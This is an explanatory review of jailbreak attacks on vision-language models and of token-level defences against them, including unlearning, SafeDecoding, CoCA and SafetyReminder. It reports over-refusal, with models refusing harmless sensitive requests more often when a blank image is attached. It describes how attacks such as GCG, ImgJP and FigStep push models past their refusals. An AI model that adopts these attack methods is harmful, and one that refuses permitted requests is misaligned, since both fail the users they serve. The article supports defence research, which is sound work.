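# Defending vision-language models against jailbreaks: token-level methods, trained defenders and how well they hold up

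## How images and text can make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. Many papers call it a multimodal large language model (MLLM). People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. GPT-4o and Gemini are commercial examples, while LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP are open-source models that researchers often use to test attacks and defences. Developers train VLMs to refuse requests for dangerous or illegal help, and a jailbreak is an input crafted to get the harmful answer anyway. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to smartphones, where it meant breaking Apple's restrictions on its devices.

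Jailbreaks were first developed for text-only chatbots, and they still work on many VLMs. Images give attackers a second way in, and most research has focused on it. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses, 58 of which involve images or video.

### From pixels to an answer

A typical open VLM has three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. A connector, often a small network called a projector, converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then reads the converted patches and the user's question as one sequence. In the notation of *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), the encoder produces $V = E(x)$ from an image $x$, the projector produces $Z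 = P(V)$, and the language model reads $Z$ followed by the embedded question, "exactly as if they were token embeddings".

A token is the unit that a language model reads and writes. In text, it is a word or part of a word. In an image, it is one of these converted patches, called a visual token. A single image can take up many tokens. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) counted 64 visual tokens for a 256-by-256-pixel image in the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, and 2,304 for a 1536-by-1536-pixel image.

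The parts vary by model. LLaVA joins the CLIP image encoder to the Vicuna language model, while MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP (also written InstructionBLIP) put an extra module, the Q-Former, between the image encoder and the language model. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) kept the basic layout with a newer encoder and language model, and *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a survey, still presents it as the standard design.

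Images are much easier for an attacker to optimise than text, because pixels can change by tiny amounts in any direction and the visual tokens change with them, whereas editing text means replacing one token from a fixed vocabulary with another. Training can also leave a VLM vulnerable. When a developer builds one by training only the connector and leaves the language model unchanged, everything the model has learned about refusing comes from text.

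To answer, the language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to an input $x$ is therefore a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\; p(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \cdots$$

In ordinary generation, the model does not revise tokens it has already produced. Each token becomes part of the input for the ones that follow, so an unusual first word can affect much of the response.

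### Why the first words matter so much

Suppose a model can open its answer to a harmful request only with a refusal ("I cannot") or an affirmative phrase such as "Sure, here is". Using invented numbers, say it goes on to write something harmful 1% of the time after a refusal and 90% of the time after an affirmative opening. Suppose also that an attack changes only how likely each opening is.

| | Refusal opening | Affirmative opening | Chance of a harmful answer |
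|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.90 ≈ 0.02 |
| After the attack | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 × 0.01 + 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.72 |

The attack only switched the model from one opening to the other. It didn't teach the model anything or change how the model continued after each opening.

Real models behave much like this. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two safety-trained text models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. They then forced the base versions, which had no safety training, to begin their answers with a refusal. Those few words made the base models look nearly as safe as the trained ones. When answers had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share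 that were harmful fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for base Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for base Gemma.

When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer to Llama-2-7B-Chat, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With forty tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%. They also measured the KL divergence, or how much two probability distributions differ, between the trained and base models at each token of a harmful answer. It was large over the first few tokens and small afterwards, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. In the extreme case they describe, training reduces the probability of the first harmful token to 0 but leaves the probability of everything after it at 1. The full harmful answer then has a probability of 0, so the model looks safe, but it will complete the answer if something gets it past the first token.

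Training examples contain whole refusals, but training mainly changes how a response opens, partly because people who write the examples do not normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway. A model that learns from its own outputs also lacks such examples, because once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings that training would penalize.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation of why safety training mostly affects the first tokens of a refusal. In standard training, the update to the correct token's score is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives that token. If "cannot" has probability 0.02, this factor is 0.98. Once the refusal has started, even a base model can guess how it continues, and for a token with probability 0.95 the factor is only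 0.05, so later tokens change little. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for two common training methods, assuming that the base model becomes almost certain of each next token. In their measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, confidence rises sharply after the first positions but not to near-certainty. They treat this as softer support for the idea, which seems right. They also show that an answer can turn harmful well after a long refusal has begun, so strengthening the opening tokens does not prevent every harmful answer.

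Training can deepen safety alignment. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on examples in which a harmful answer begins and then turns into a refusal. When five harmful tokens were supplied, the share of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. Against GCG, an attack that optimises text, it fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged training method that suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method, averaged over positions 20 to 100 of an answer. However, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow alignment as the known condition of current language models. These experiments all used text-only models, but they are relevant to VLMs because a VLM uses the same kind of language model to write its answer token by token.

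### What the attacker and the defender optimise

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *BlueSuffix*, state the contest compactly. Let $x_v$ be the image, $x_t$ the text and $y^*$ a harmful answer. The attacker looks for a transformation $\mathcal{A}$ of the input that makes this answer as likely as possible:

$$\max_{\mathcal{A}} \; \log p(y^* \mid \mathcal{A}(x_v, x_t))$$

The defender receives the altered pair $(x_v^*, x_t^*)$ and looks for a transformation $\mathcal{D}$ that makes the same answer as unlikely as possible:

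$$\min_{\mathcal{D}} \; \log p(y^* \mid \mathcal{D}(x_v^*, x_t^*))$$

The logarithm turns the long product of token probabilities into a sum, which is easier to optimise. In the invented example, the attack raised the log-probability of the affirmative opening from about −4.6 to about −0.2. Attackers often must also keep the change to each pixel below a small bound so that a person would not notice it.

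A defender can also change the model instead of its input. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) proposes SafeMLLM, a training method that does this. BlueSuffix leaves the model unchanged, cleans the image and the text, and appends a short defensive text to the prompt.

In practice, $y^*$ is seldom a complete harmful answer, because someone would have to write one for every request, which Yin and colleagues note takes a lot of manual work. Many attacks instead target an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is", and rely on the model to continue. Making this opening more likely doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. Even if an attack makes it much more likely, a refusal may remain likely enough for the model to generate one. The model may also open agreeably and then decline, as deeper safety training teaches it to do.

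### The attacks and test sets by name

Seven attacks come up again and again in the results on VLM defences.

- VAA, from *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023), adds optimised noise to an image. It trains the noise on a small collection of toxic text, so that one image can serve for many different requests.
- ImgJP, from *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (2024), also optimises an image, but its target is an affirmative reply to the harmful question. An image made with a small set of questions also worked on 300 others.
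- GCG, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), appends a string of tokens to the request and swaps them until an affirmative opening becomes likely. The result usually reads as gibberish.
- AutoDAN, from *AutoDAN* (2023), searches for natural-sounding text with a genetic algorithm, which makes its prompts harder to filter out by their oddness.
- BAP, from *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt* (2024), works on both inputs at once. It combines an image perturbation that does not depend on the question with a rewritten text prompt.
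- FigStep, from *FigStep* (2023), moves the harmful words out of the text and into a picture of those words. It needs no access to the model's insides.
- MM-SafetyBench, from *MM-SafetyBench* (2023), pairs a question with an image related to its harmful subject, in some cases with the key words drawn in. The name covers both the attack and the set of test questions.

ImgJP and GCG optimise for an affirmative opening to the answer, so a defence that makes such openings unlikely works directly against them. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench do not optimise for any opening and instead depend on the model failing to treat a request as harmful when part of it arrives as a picture.

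That failure is common, at least in open models. *MMAligner* (2026) tested unsafe requests from MM-SafetyBench as plain text and with images, and found that the average refusal rate across four open models dropped by 31.61% with images. LLaVA and its successor LLaVA-NeXT refused fewer than 5% of these requests when they came with images. *MMAligner* had another model check whether the answers dealt with the harmful request, and on that basis attributes the drop to a failure of the safety mechanism rather than a failure to understand the images. *MM-SafetyBench* had already found that LLaVA-1.5 went back to refusing when the image was irrelevant. It hypothesized that a relevant image activates the part of the model trained to connect pictures with words, and that the data for this training did not teach the model to refuse.

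Most defence papers take their harmful requests from a few datasets. AdvBench came with GCG, and Harmful Instructions, which has only 40 prompts, came with VAA. SafeBench-Tiny comes from FigStep, and RedTeam-2K was used to test BlueSuffix. Newer datasets have more detailed labels. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) labels each case by how severe the harm is and how well the text and the image each hide it, and tests 17 models on these cases.

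### What the attacker knows

To interpret an attack result, we need to know what access the attacker had to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output. VAA, ImgJP and GCG need this access. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Of the 65 studies in the survey by Jain and colleagues, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 something in between, and 9 a mix of these.

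Yin and colleagues tested a version of LLaVA trained with VLGuard, a safety fine-tuning method that teaches refusals from examples of toxic images and questions. The model resisted FigStep but not ImgJP or GCG, both of which used the fine-tuned model's gradients.

A transferred attack is one that the attacker builds on one model, or on the target without its defence, and then uses unchanged. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a direct attack, which is built on the same model it targets. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence, or gets feedback from it, and optimises against the model and the defence together. These categories are separate from how much access the attacker has to the model. If an attacker with full white-box access to LLaVA makes an adversarial image and then sends it to a copy of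 LLaVA behind an image filter, the attack on the filtered system is still a transferred one.

Defence papers assume very different attackers. Yin and colleagues assume that the defended model's parameters and gradients are public, so attackers can optimise against it directly. Zhao and colleagues give the defender no access to the model's internals and assume that attackers design their prompts "secretly and independently", which excludes an attacker who first studies their defence, BlueSuffix. They call this setting "black-box", a term that describes the defender's access but is easy to misread as describing the attacker's.

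### Counting successes and refusals

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR). For each of $N$ attempts, a judge $J$ reads the request $P_i$ and the response $R_i$ and returns 1 for a harmful answer or 0 for anything else:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J(R_i; P_i)$$

The judge may be a person or a program that looks for set phrases, but it is often another language model, such as the GPT-4 judge used by Qi and colleagues. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that the judge is only a stand-in for the researchers' definition of harm, and that two ASRs may not measure the same thing. One reason is that the number of attempts can differ. If a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time, at least one of fifty independent attempts will succeed about 92% of the time, and a paper could honestly report either number as its ASR.

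Automatic judges often misclassify the answers that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such judges against 6,642 human labels, on answers from four text models under five attacks, and found average accuracy only slightly better than chance. The sample makes the judges look worse than they would in everyday use, because people labelled only answers that one automatic judge had already marked as harmful. This deliberately left out plain refusals, which any judge gets right. The paper also found that judge errors inflate the measured success of some attacks more than others. A method that samples thousands of answers gives the judge thousands of chances to mark a harmless one as harmful. The paper proposes multiplying the attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are correct. With a reported ASR of 40% and a precision of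 0.6, the corrected figure is 24%. This correction doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge missed.

Even with a perfect judge, ASR would not measure over-refusal, which is a bigger problem than judge errors. Over-refusal is when a defence makes a model refuse a harmless request or answer it badly. A model that refuses everything is useless but has an ASR of zero, so a low ASR can coexist with a great deal of over-refusal.

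Zhang and colleagues give a striking case in which there was no defence at all. They sent text requests to four commercial models, with and without a blank white image attached. The image carries no information about the request. These are the percentages of harmless requests that the models refused, without and then with the blank image:

| Model | Neutral requests | Harmless requests on sensitive subjects |
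|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 |

On a matched set of harmful requests, the same blank image lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 5 to 18 points. Judged by ASR alone, adding a blank image would look like a modest but effective defence. In the three models where the blank image had increased refusals, an instruction to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 points of that increase.

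This result's apparent conflict with the finding that images weaken refusal may come from differences in the images and models tested. MM-SafetyBench uses pictures related to the harmful request, whereas a blank canvas shows nothing. Zhang and colleagues found no rise in refusals in three open-weight models but a rise of 28 to 32 points in Qwen3-VL-8B, so the effect seems to depend on how developers trained each model.

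To check that SafeMLLM does no damage, Yin and colleagues used 100 questions from LLaVA's instruction data and MM-Vet, a general test of skill with images. These are sensible checks of ordinary ability, but a defence could keep its MM-Vet score and still refuse many people's legitimate questions about privacy or self-harm. In three of the four commercial models, refusals of sensitive but harmless requests rose or fell while refusals of neutral requests barely changed.

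## Making harmful answer tokens less likely: unlearning and decoding

A defender can make a harmful answer improbable by lowering the probability of its tokens. One way is to change the model's weights in advance, which takes training time once and makes harmful text unlikely in every conversation. Another is to adjust the probabilities while the model writes, which takes extra computation on every answer but lets a developer turn the defence up or down without retraining.

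### Unlearning harmful text

Machine unlearning is further training that removes something a model has learned, such as private or copyrighted material. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) asked whether a VLM could unlearn harmful answers by training on text alone. They reasoned that a single language model handles both text and image input, so if it stops continuing harmful text, it should matter less whether a request arrives as words or as a picture. Training on text alone would also spare developers from collecting harmful image-text pairs, which could never cover every combination of picture and question.

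Chakraborty and colleagues froze the image encoder and the projector and trained only the language model. Let $\ell(x, y) = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ be the usual training loss, which is small when the model finds the answer $y$ likely. Written as one quantity to minimise, their method is

$$L = -0.5\,\ell(x_{\text{harm}}, y_{\text{harm}}) + \ell(x_{\text{harm}}, y_{\text{refuse}}) + \text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x_{\text{normal}}) \,\|\, p_t(\cdot \mid x_{\text{normal}})\big)$$

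The minus sign on the first term reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the harmful answer less likely. This is known as gradient ascent. The second term teaches the model a preferred reply to the same request, such as "I cannot assist with this". The third term preserves normal behaviour by penalising any difference between the original model $p_0$ and the current model $p_t$ on harmless questions.

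The first term, gradient ascent, needs the other two because on its own it would keep changing the model long after the harmful answer had become improbable. The gradient on a token's score is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so in ordinary training it shrinks as the model learns. With the sign reversed, it grows as the token becomes less likely.

The harmful examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a text dataset, and the harmless ones from TruthfulQA. Chakraborty and colleagues then attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B with two existing collections of image-and-text jailbreaks. Jailbreak in Pieces pairs a harmless-looking instruction with a harmful image, and miniJailBreakV is a sample from a set of 28,000 attacks. The table gives the ASR in per cent before and after unlearning, as scored by two automatic judges.

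| Model and attack set | Llama Guard | Refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, Jailbreak in Pieces | 75.7 → 7.5 | 91.0 → 8.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, miniJailBreakV | 37.5 → 1.8 | 66.4 → 5.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6, Jailbreak in Pieces | 54.9 → 2.1 | 68.1 → 1.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6, miniJailBreakV | 40.7 → 1.6 | 64.6 → 4.9 |

Llama Guard is a language model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. The other judge counts an attack as successful whenever the answer lacks a set phrase such as "I cannot assist". That judge deserves less weight here because the second loss term trains the model to produce such phrases. Human ratings support the result, however. Three volunteers rated 252 answers without knowing which version of the model had written each one. By their ratings, the ASR on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 92.0% to 7.7% for Jailbreak in Pieces and from 53.8% to 5.7% for FigStep. The sample is small, but the drop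 is far too large to be explained by errors in the automatic judges.

Chakraborty and colleagues also ran the same unlearning method on pictures from FigStep. This took 14.7 hours on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 2.2 hours for text-only unlearning, and worked less well, leaving an ASR of 28.5% on Jailbreak in Pieces, measured with Llama Guard. They conclude that adding images to unlearning brings no benefit. The comparison doesn't quite show that, because FigStep is small and contains only pictures of text, and they attribute the gap to its narrow coverage. Ordinary fine-tuning on JailBreakV, a more varied set of images and text, reduced the ASR on Jailbreak in Pieces to 7.9%, almost level with text-only unlearning. The variety of the harmful examples seems to matter more than whether they include pictures.

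Unlearning barely changed how accurately the models answered questions about pictures. Accuracy on VQA-v2, a standard test, went from 68.2% to 68.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 75.7% to 75.5% for LLaVA-1.6. Text answers got worse, mainly for LLaVA-1.5. A model that predicts human preferences scored its answers to unseen TruthfulQA questions at 0.31, down from 0.49, while LLaVA-1.6 fell only from 1.25 to 1.20. None of these scores measures over-refusal, where a model refuses sensitive but harmless requests. The method adds no step when the model answers, so it should cause no delay. Both attack collections predate the defence, so the attackers knew nothing about it.

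### Tracing a single harmful token

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every token in a harmful answer, including words such as "the" and "then". In *SafeLLM*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead look for the token that contributes most to the harm and the part of the network that produces it. The three models they worked with, Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-J-6B, are all text-only.

Their method relies on a particular way of reading the feed-forward network, a component in every layer of a language model. On this reading, the network is a kind of memory. It compares its input with many stored patterns, called keys, and each key has a stored output, called a value. The result is a weighted sum,

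$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is a value and $m_i$ measures how strongly its key matched the input. Each piece $m_i v_i$ makes some words more likely and others less likely, so it is possible to work out which pieces favoured a given harmful word.

SafeLLM first has the model answer a prompt and scores the answer for harm, combining an external classifier with the model's own judgement. If the score is above a threshold, the method estimates how much the feed-forward pieces contributed to each token and picks the token with the highest score. It then switches off the feed-forward network one layer at a time to find the layer where this token's probability drops most. Finally, it edits that layer's output weights $W_0$ by adding a change $\Delta$ that solves

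$$\min_{\Delta} \; \|(W_0 + \Delta)K_{h} - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Delta K_{b}\| \le \theta\,\|K_{b}\|$$

Here $K_h$ holds the keys that lead to the harmful token, $V$ is the edit's target output, and $K_b$ holds keys from benign text. The constraint uses $\theta$ to limit how much the edit may disturb benign text. The problem has a closed-form solution, so the edit itself needs no long training run. Because the keys encode the words before the token, the edit targets a word in its harmful context and should leave it available elsewhere.

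In GPT-J, Li and colleagues found that a few pieces had most of the influence on a given token, which makes such a targeted edit plausible. In one of their examples, the probability of a harmful phrase fell from 0.529 to almost zero.

SafeLLM was tested on harmful questions combined with 15 jailbreak prompts, which were built using four methods, including GCG, and were not tailored to the edited models. On questions from AdvBench, which was also used for training, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 84.1% to 4.2% for Vicuna and from 76.0% to 5.1% for Llama 2. On new questions from StrongReject, it fell from 79.7% to 6.2% for Vicuna, while preference training, a common alternative that teaches a model to favour safe answers, reduced it only to 21.9%. SafeLLM's advantage over preference training is larger on the new questions, which are the better test.

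Li and colleagues report that the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 37% of AdvBench's plain harmful questions, with no jailbreak. That baseline is hard to believe, as the same model answered 0% in the SafeDecoding experiments described below. A different judge or different questions could explain the gap, but it is a reason to trust the comparisons within SafeLLM's tables more than the absolute rates.

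SafeLLM also made harmful text very improbable. Perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a text lower probability, rose from 16.3 to about 2.9 billion on harmful content for Vicuna. A model that guessed evenly among Vicuna's 32,000 possible tokens would score 32,000, so the edited model suppresses this text rather than merely lacking knowledge of it. On benign text, Vicuna's perplexity rose only from 15.4 to 16.3. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 66.6% to 69.2%, but Llama 2's fell from 93.6% to 89.1%. As with textual unlearning, the edited model runs with no extra step. These tests also do not count refusals of harmless requests.

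Li and colleagues' tests with reworded questions show that the forgetting carries over to new wordings, but not that it is irreversible, as they claim. It is also unclear how well the method would work on a VLM. The textual unlearning result is encouraging, because a change learned from text also protected against images. But SafeLLM's edit is much narrower, and an image could lead to the same harmful word through keys that the text prompts never activated.

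### Adjusting the first two tokens

Decoding-time defences rely on the observation that a successful jailbreak rarely rules out a refusal altogether. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, examined Vicuna-7B's next-token probabilities under a GCG attack. "Sure" was by far the most likely opening, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which typically begin refusals, were still among the top candidates, so the defence only has to reorder these candidates.

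SafeDecoding uses a second copy of the model, called the expert, to decide which tokens to raise. To make the expert, Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful questions, had the model answer them, kept only the answers that GPT-4 judged to be proper refusals, and fine-tuned the model on these. When a user sends a request, both the original model and the expert compute probabilities for the next token. SafeDecoding keeps only tokens that rank high in both lists, extending the lists until they have at least five in common, and gives each token the value

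$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\big(p_{\text{expert}}(x) - p(x)\big)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this would be the expert's probability. Xu and colleagues use $\alpha = 3$, which moves three times as far in the expert's direction. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and the expert gives it 0.3. The new value is 0.8 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.7, and "Sure" cannot be chosen because the method picks the token with the highest value. On a harmless question the two models should largely agree, so the adjustment should be small.

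SafeDecoding adjusts only the first two tokens and then lets the original model continue alone. Xu and colleagues worried that adjusting every token would be slow and make answers too cautious, and they relied on GCG's finding that an affirmative opening is enough to produce a harmful answer. Their method uses the shallowness of safety training in the defender's favour, since changing two tokens can restore a refusal as well as break it. SafeMLLM later built a similar contrast between affirmative and refusing replies into its training loss.

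SafeDecoding cut the attack success rate on Vicuna from 100% to 4% for GCG and from 88% to 0% for AutoDAN. DeepInception, a hand-designed attack, succeeded every time against the undefended model and at least 88% of the time against each of six other defences, but never against SafeDecoding. Llama 2 already resisted most of the attacks without a defence, and SafeDecoding reduced GCG's success rate on it from 32% to 0%. SafeDecoding increased the average time per token by only 7% for Vicuna and 3% for Llama 2.

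Xu and colleagues did not report a refusal rate on harmless requests in these comparisons, but they measured general usefulness with MT-Bench, which scores chat answers from 1 to 10. Vicuna's score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07. MT-Bench can at least detect severe over-refusal, since Llama 2's score fell to 1.31 under another defence in the comparison, which asks the model to check its own output for harm.

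The ASR figures have a weakness that matters for this method in particular. The judge marks an answer as safe if it contains a refusal phrase, so an answer that begins with a refusal and then complies counts as a success for the defence. Xu and colleagues report such answers in 31 of 250 responses, which they call rare, although it is about 12%. GPT-4's harmfulness ratings are reassuring, at least for Vicuna. On a scale from 1 to 5, the defended answers averaged no higher than 1.44 for any attack.

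The attacks do not appear to have been designed against SafeDecoding. Xu and colleagues expect that attackers will try to get around it and suggest choosing $\alpha$ and the number of adjusted tokens at random, but they leave this to future work. They had not tested SafeDecoding on multimodal models and said it was an open question whether its central insight would hold there.

### Amplifying a safety principle

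*CoCA*, short for Constitutional Calibration (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2024), applies a closely related idea to VLMs. The researchers first noticed that LLaVA became somewhat safer when they added a principle such as "The assistant cannot provide answers related to illegal activities" to its instructions. The model's text-based safety training evidently still had some effect on requests that came with images. CoCA amplifies the effect of this principle without any training.

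Before each token, the model computes its scores twice, once with the safety principle in its instructions and once without. These scores, called logits, can be any number, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If $z_S$ are the scores with the principle and $z$ the scores without it, CoCA uses

$$p(x_n) = \text{softmax}\big(z_S + \alpha\,(z_S - z)\big)$$

with $\alpha = 4$ in the main experiments. This is the standard form of contrastive decoding, a family of methods that steer a model by comparing two sets of scores. As Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Beyond Tokens*, describe, earlier methods in this family made text less toxic or kept VLMs from describing things that are not in the picture.

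In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies each token's probability under the principle, $p_S$, by $(p_S/p)^{\alpha}$ and then rescales the results to sum to one. If the principle doubles a token's probability and $\alpha = 4$, the factor is 2⁴, or 16.

Suppose the first token can be "Sure", which begins a compliant answer; "I", which begins a refusal; or "The", which begins a description of the picture. The principle lowers the score of "Sure" by 0.5, raises that of "I" by 0.5 and leaves that of "The" unchanged.

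| Token | Score without principle | Score with principle | Score after CoCA | Probability without principle | Probability with principle | Probability after CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| "I" | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| "The" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The new score for "Sure" is 3.5 + 4 × (3.5 − 4.0) = 1.5. With the principle alone, "Sure" is still the most likely opening by a wide margin, but amplifying the same small shift makes a refusal the most likely outcome.

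Gao and colleagues tested CoCA mainly on LLaVA-1.5-7B with MM-SafetyBench, using GPT-4 as the judge. Averaged over the six categories of harm that they report, the ASR in per cent was:

| Image | No defence | Principle only | CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful words shown as a picture | 57.2 | 43.3 | 25.5 |
| Generated picture of the subject | 25.6 | 22.3 | 18.6 |
| Picture and words together | 62.5 | 60.5 | 47.7 |

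CoCA helped with every type of image, but nearly half of the attacks still succeeded when the image combined a picture with text. On FigStep, the ASR fell from 76.0% to 42.7%. The larger LLaVA-13B benefited more, with its ASR falling from 36.1% to 4.1% on images of text about illegal activity. Gao and colleagues suggest that larger models follow instructions better, so the principle changes their scores more.

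These results also depend on information that a deployed system would not have. In the main experiments, each category of harm had its own principle, so questions about malware came with a principle that mentioned malware. Gao and colleagues also tested a single general principle on three of the categories, using pictures of words. With that principle, the ASR rose from 27.3% to 45.5% for malware and from 17.5% to 28.8% for illegal activity, but fell from 17.7% to 14.1% for hate speech.

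CoCA did worse with a more detailed principle. Adding a principle that listed examples of illegal activities, such as drug trafficking and fraud, to the instructions lowered the ASR from 52.5% to 41.2%, but amplifying it with CoCA raised the ASR to 54.6%, above that of the undefended model. Gao and colleagues think the difference in scores becomes confusing when the principle is complex. Another possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the list makes the words it contains more likely, and CoCA amplifies this effect along with the caution. In either case, the formula amplifies every change the principle causes, whether or not it relates to safety.

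The model did about as well on ordinary tasks as before. Its MM-Vet score rose from 31.6 to 32.8, and its accuracy on two question-answering tests fell by less than one point. Gao and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless requests or report a delay. Computing two sets of scores for every token takes roughly twice the work, though the two can run in parallel. All the attacks were ready-made images from MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, made without knowledge of the defence, and none was an optimised image such as ImgJP.

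### Checking again while the answer is under way

A harmful answer from a VLM often ends with a warning that the activity it has just explained is illegal or dangerous. Tang, Xin and colleagues call this delayed safety awareness in *SafetyReminder* (AAAI 2026). They found that cautionary words in the answers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B appear mostly at the beginning and the end. Their defence tries to make the final warning come earlier.

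They insert a soft prompt into the answer, after the text that the model has already written. The soft prompt consists of four vectors that enter the model in the same way as tokens but do not correspond to any words. The rest of the model stays frozen, so the main training stage changes only these vectors.

A small classifier determines when to use it. To train the classifier, Tang and colleagues gave the model 256 harmful and 256 harmless text prompts and recorded its hidden state, the internal vector from which it predicts the next token. They kept only the few directions in which the vectors varied most, then fitted a linear classifier to separate the two groups. They used text alone at this stage because images can weaken the model's safety behaviour.

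To train the soft prompt, they simulated answers that were already under way. For a harmful request, they cut a harmful answer at a random point, added the soft prompt, and trained it so that the model would continue with a refusal. For a harmless request, they cut a normal answer and trained the soft prompt so that the model would carry on as if nothing had happened. The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{gen}} + \lambda L_{\text{cls}}$$

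where $L_{\text{gen}}$ measures how well the model produces these continuations, $L_{\text{cls}}$ measures how well the classifier can tell harmful from harmless cases once the soft prompt is in place, and $\lambda$ is 0.05.

During use, the system pauses after every 16 tokens, temporarily adds the soft prompt and runs the classifier. If the classifier's score is above 0.8, the soft prompt stays and the model switches to a refusal. Otherwise the system removes the prompt and the answer continues.

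The defense depended on the generation loss. Training with both losses cut the average ASR over four tests on LLaVA from 78.4% to 6.2%. The average was 19.7% without the classification loss and 74.7% without the generation loss. Tang and colleagues suspect that without the generation loss, the soft prompt learned to satisfy the classifier by making the model represent requests as harmful internally, while the model went on answering them.

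The full results, in per cent ASR with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, cover three sets of harmful requests and three optimised attacks:

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 74.9 → 2.6 | 26.6 → 0.3 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 58.2 → 12.7 | 13.2 → 1.3 |
| SPA-VL | 45.6 → 1.5 | 1.5 → 0.4 |
| ImgJP | 86.6 → 4.4 | 97.4 → 8.0 |
| GCG | 94.0 → 5.0 | 79.0 → 9.0 |
| BAP | 97.0 → 4.0 | 82.0 → 9.0 |

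This is the broadest test of the methods discussed so far, and the only one of the three decoding experiments to include optimised images. SPA-VL is the easiest of the six tests, because the soft prompt's harmful training examples came from the same dataset. The other tests show that the defence also works on requests unlike its training examples.

Tang and colleagues also measured refusals directly. On MM-Vet, the refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 3.7% for LLaVA and from 3.7% to 4.1% for Qwen2-VL, with almost no change in answer quality. They did not measure refusals on harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

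They did not report the delay. An answer of 256 tokens, the maximum in their tests, needs 16 checks. If each check takes one additional pass through the model, that is about 6% more passes. More frequent checks would catch harm sooner but require more computation. At the chosen interval, a harmful answer can run for 16 tokens before the first check, and users would see those tokens if the text is shown as it is generated.

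The optimised attacks targeted the model's answers. Tang and colleagues describe no attack that also tried to keep the classifier's score below 0.8 or counteract the soft prompt, so the results do not cover an attacker who knows about the defence.

### Harmful answers that open some other way

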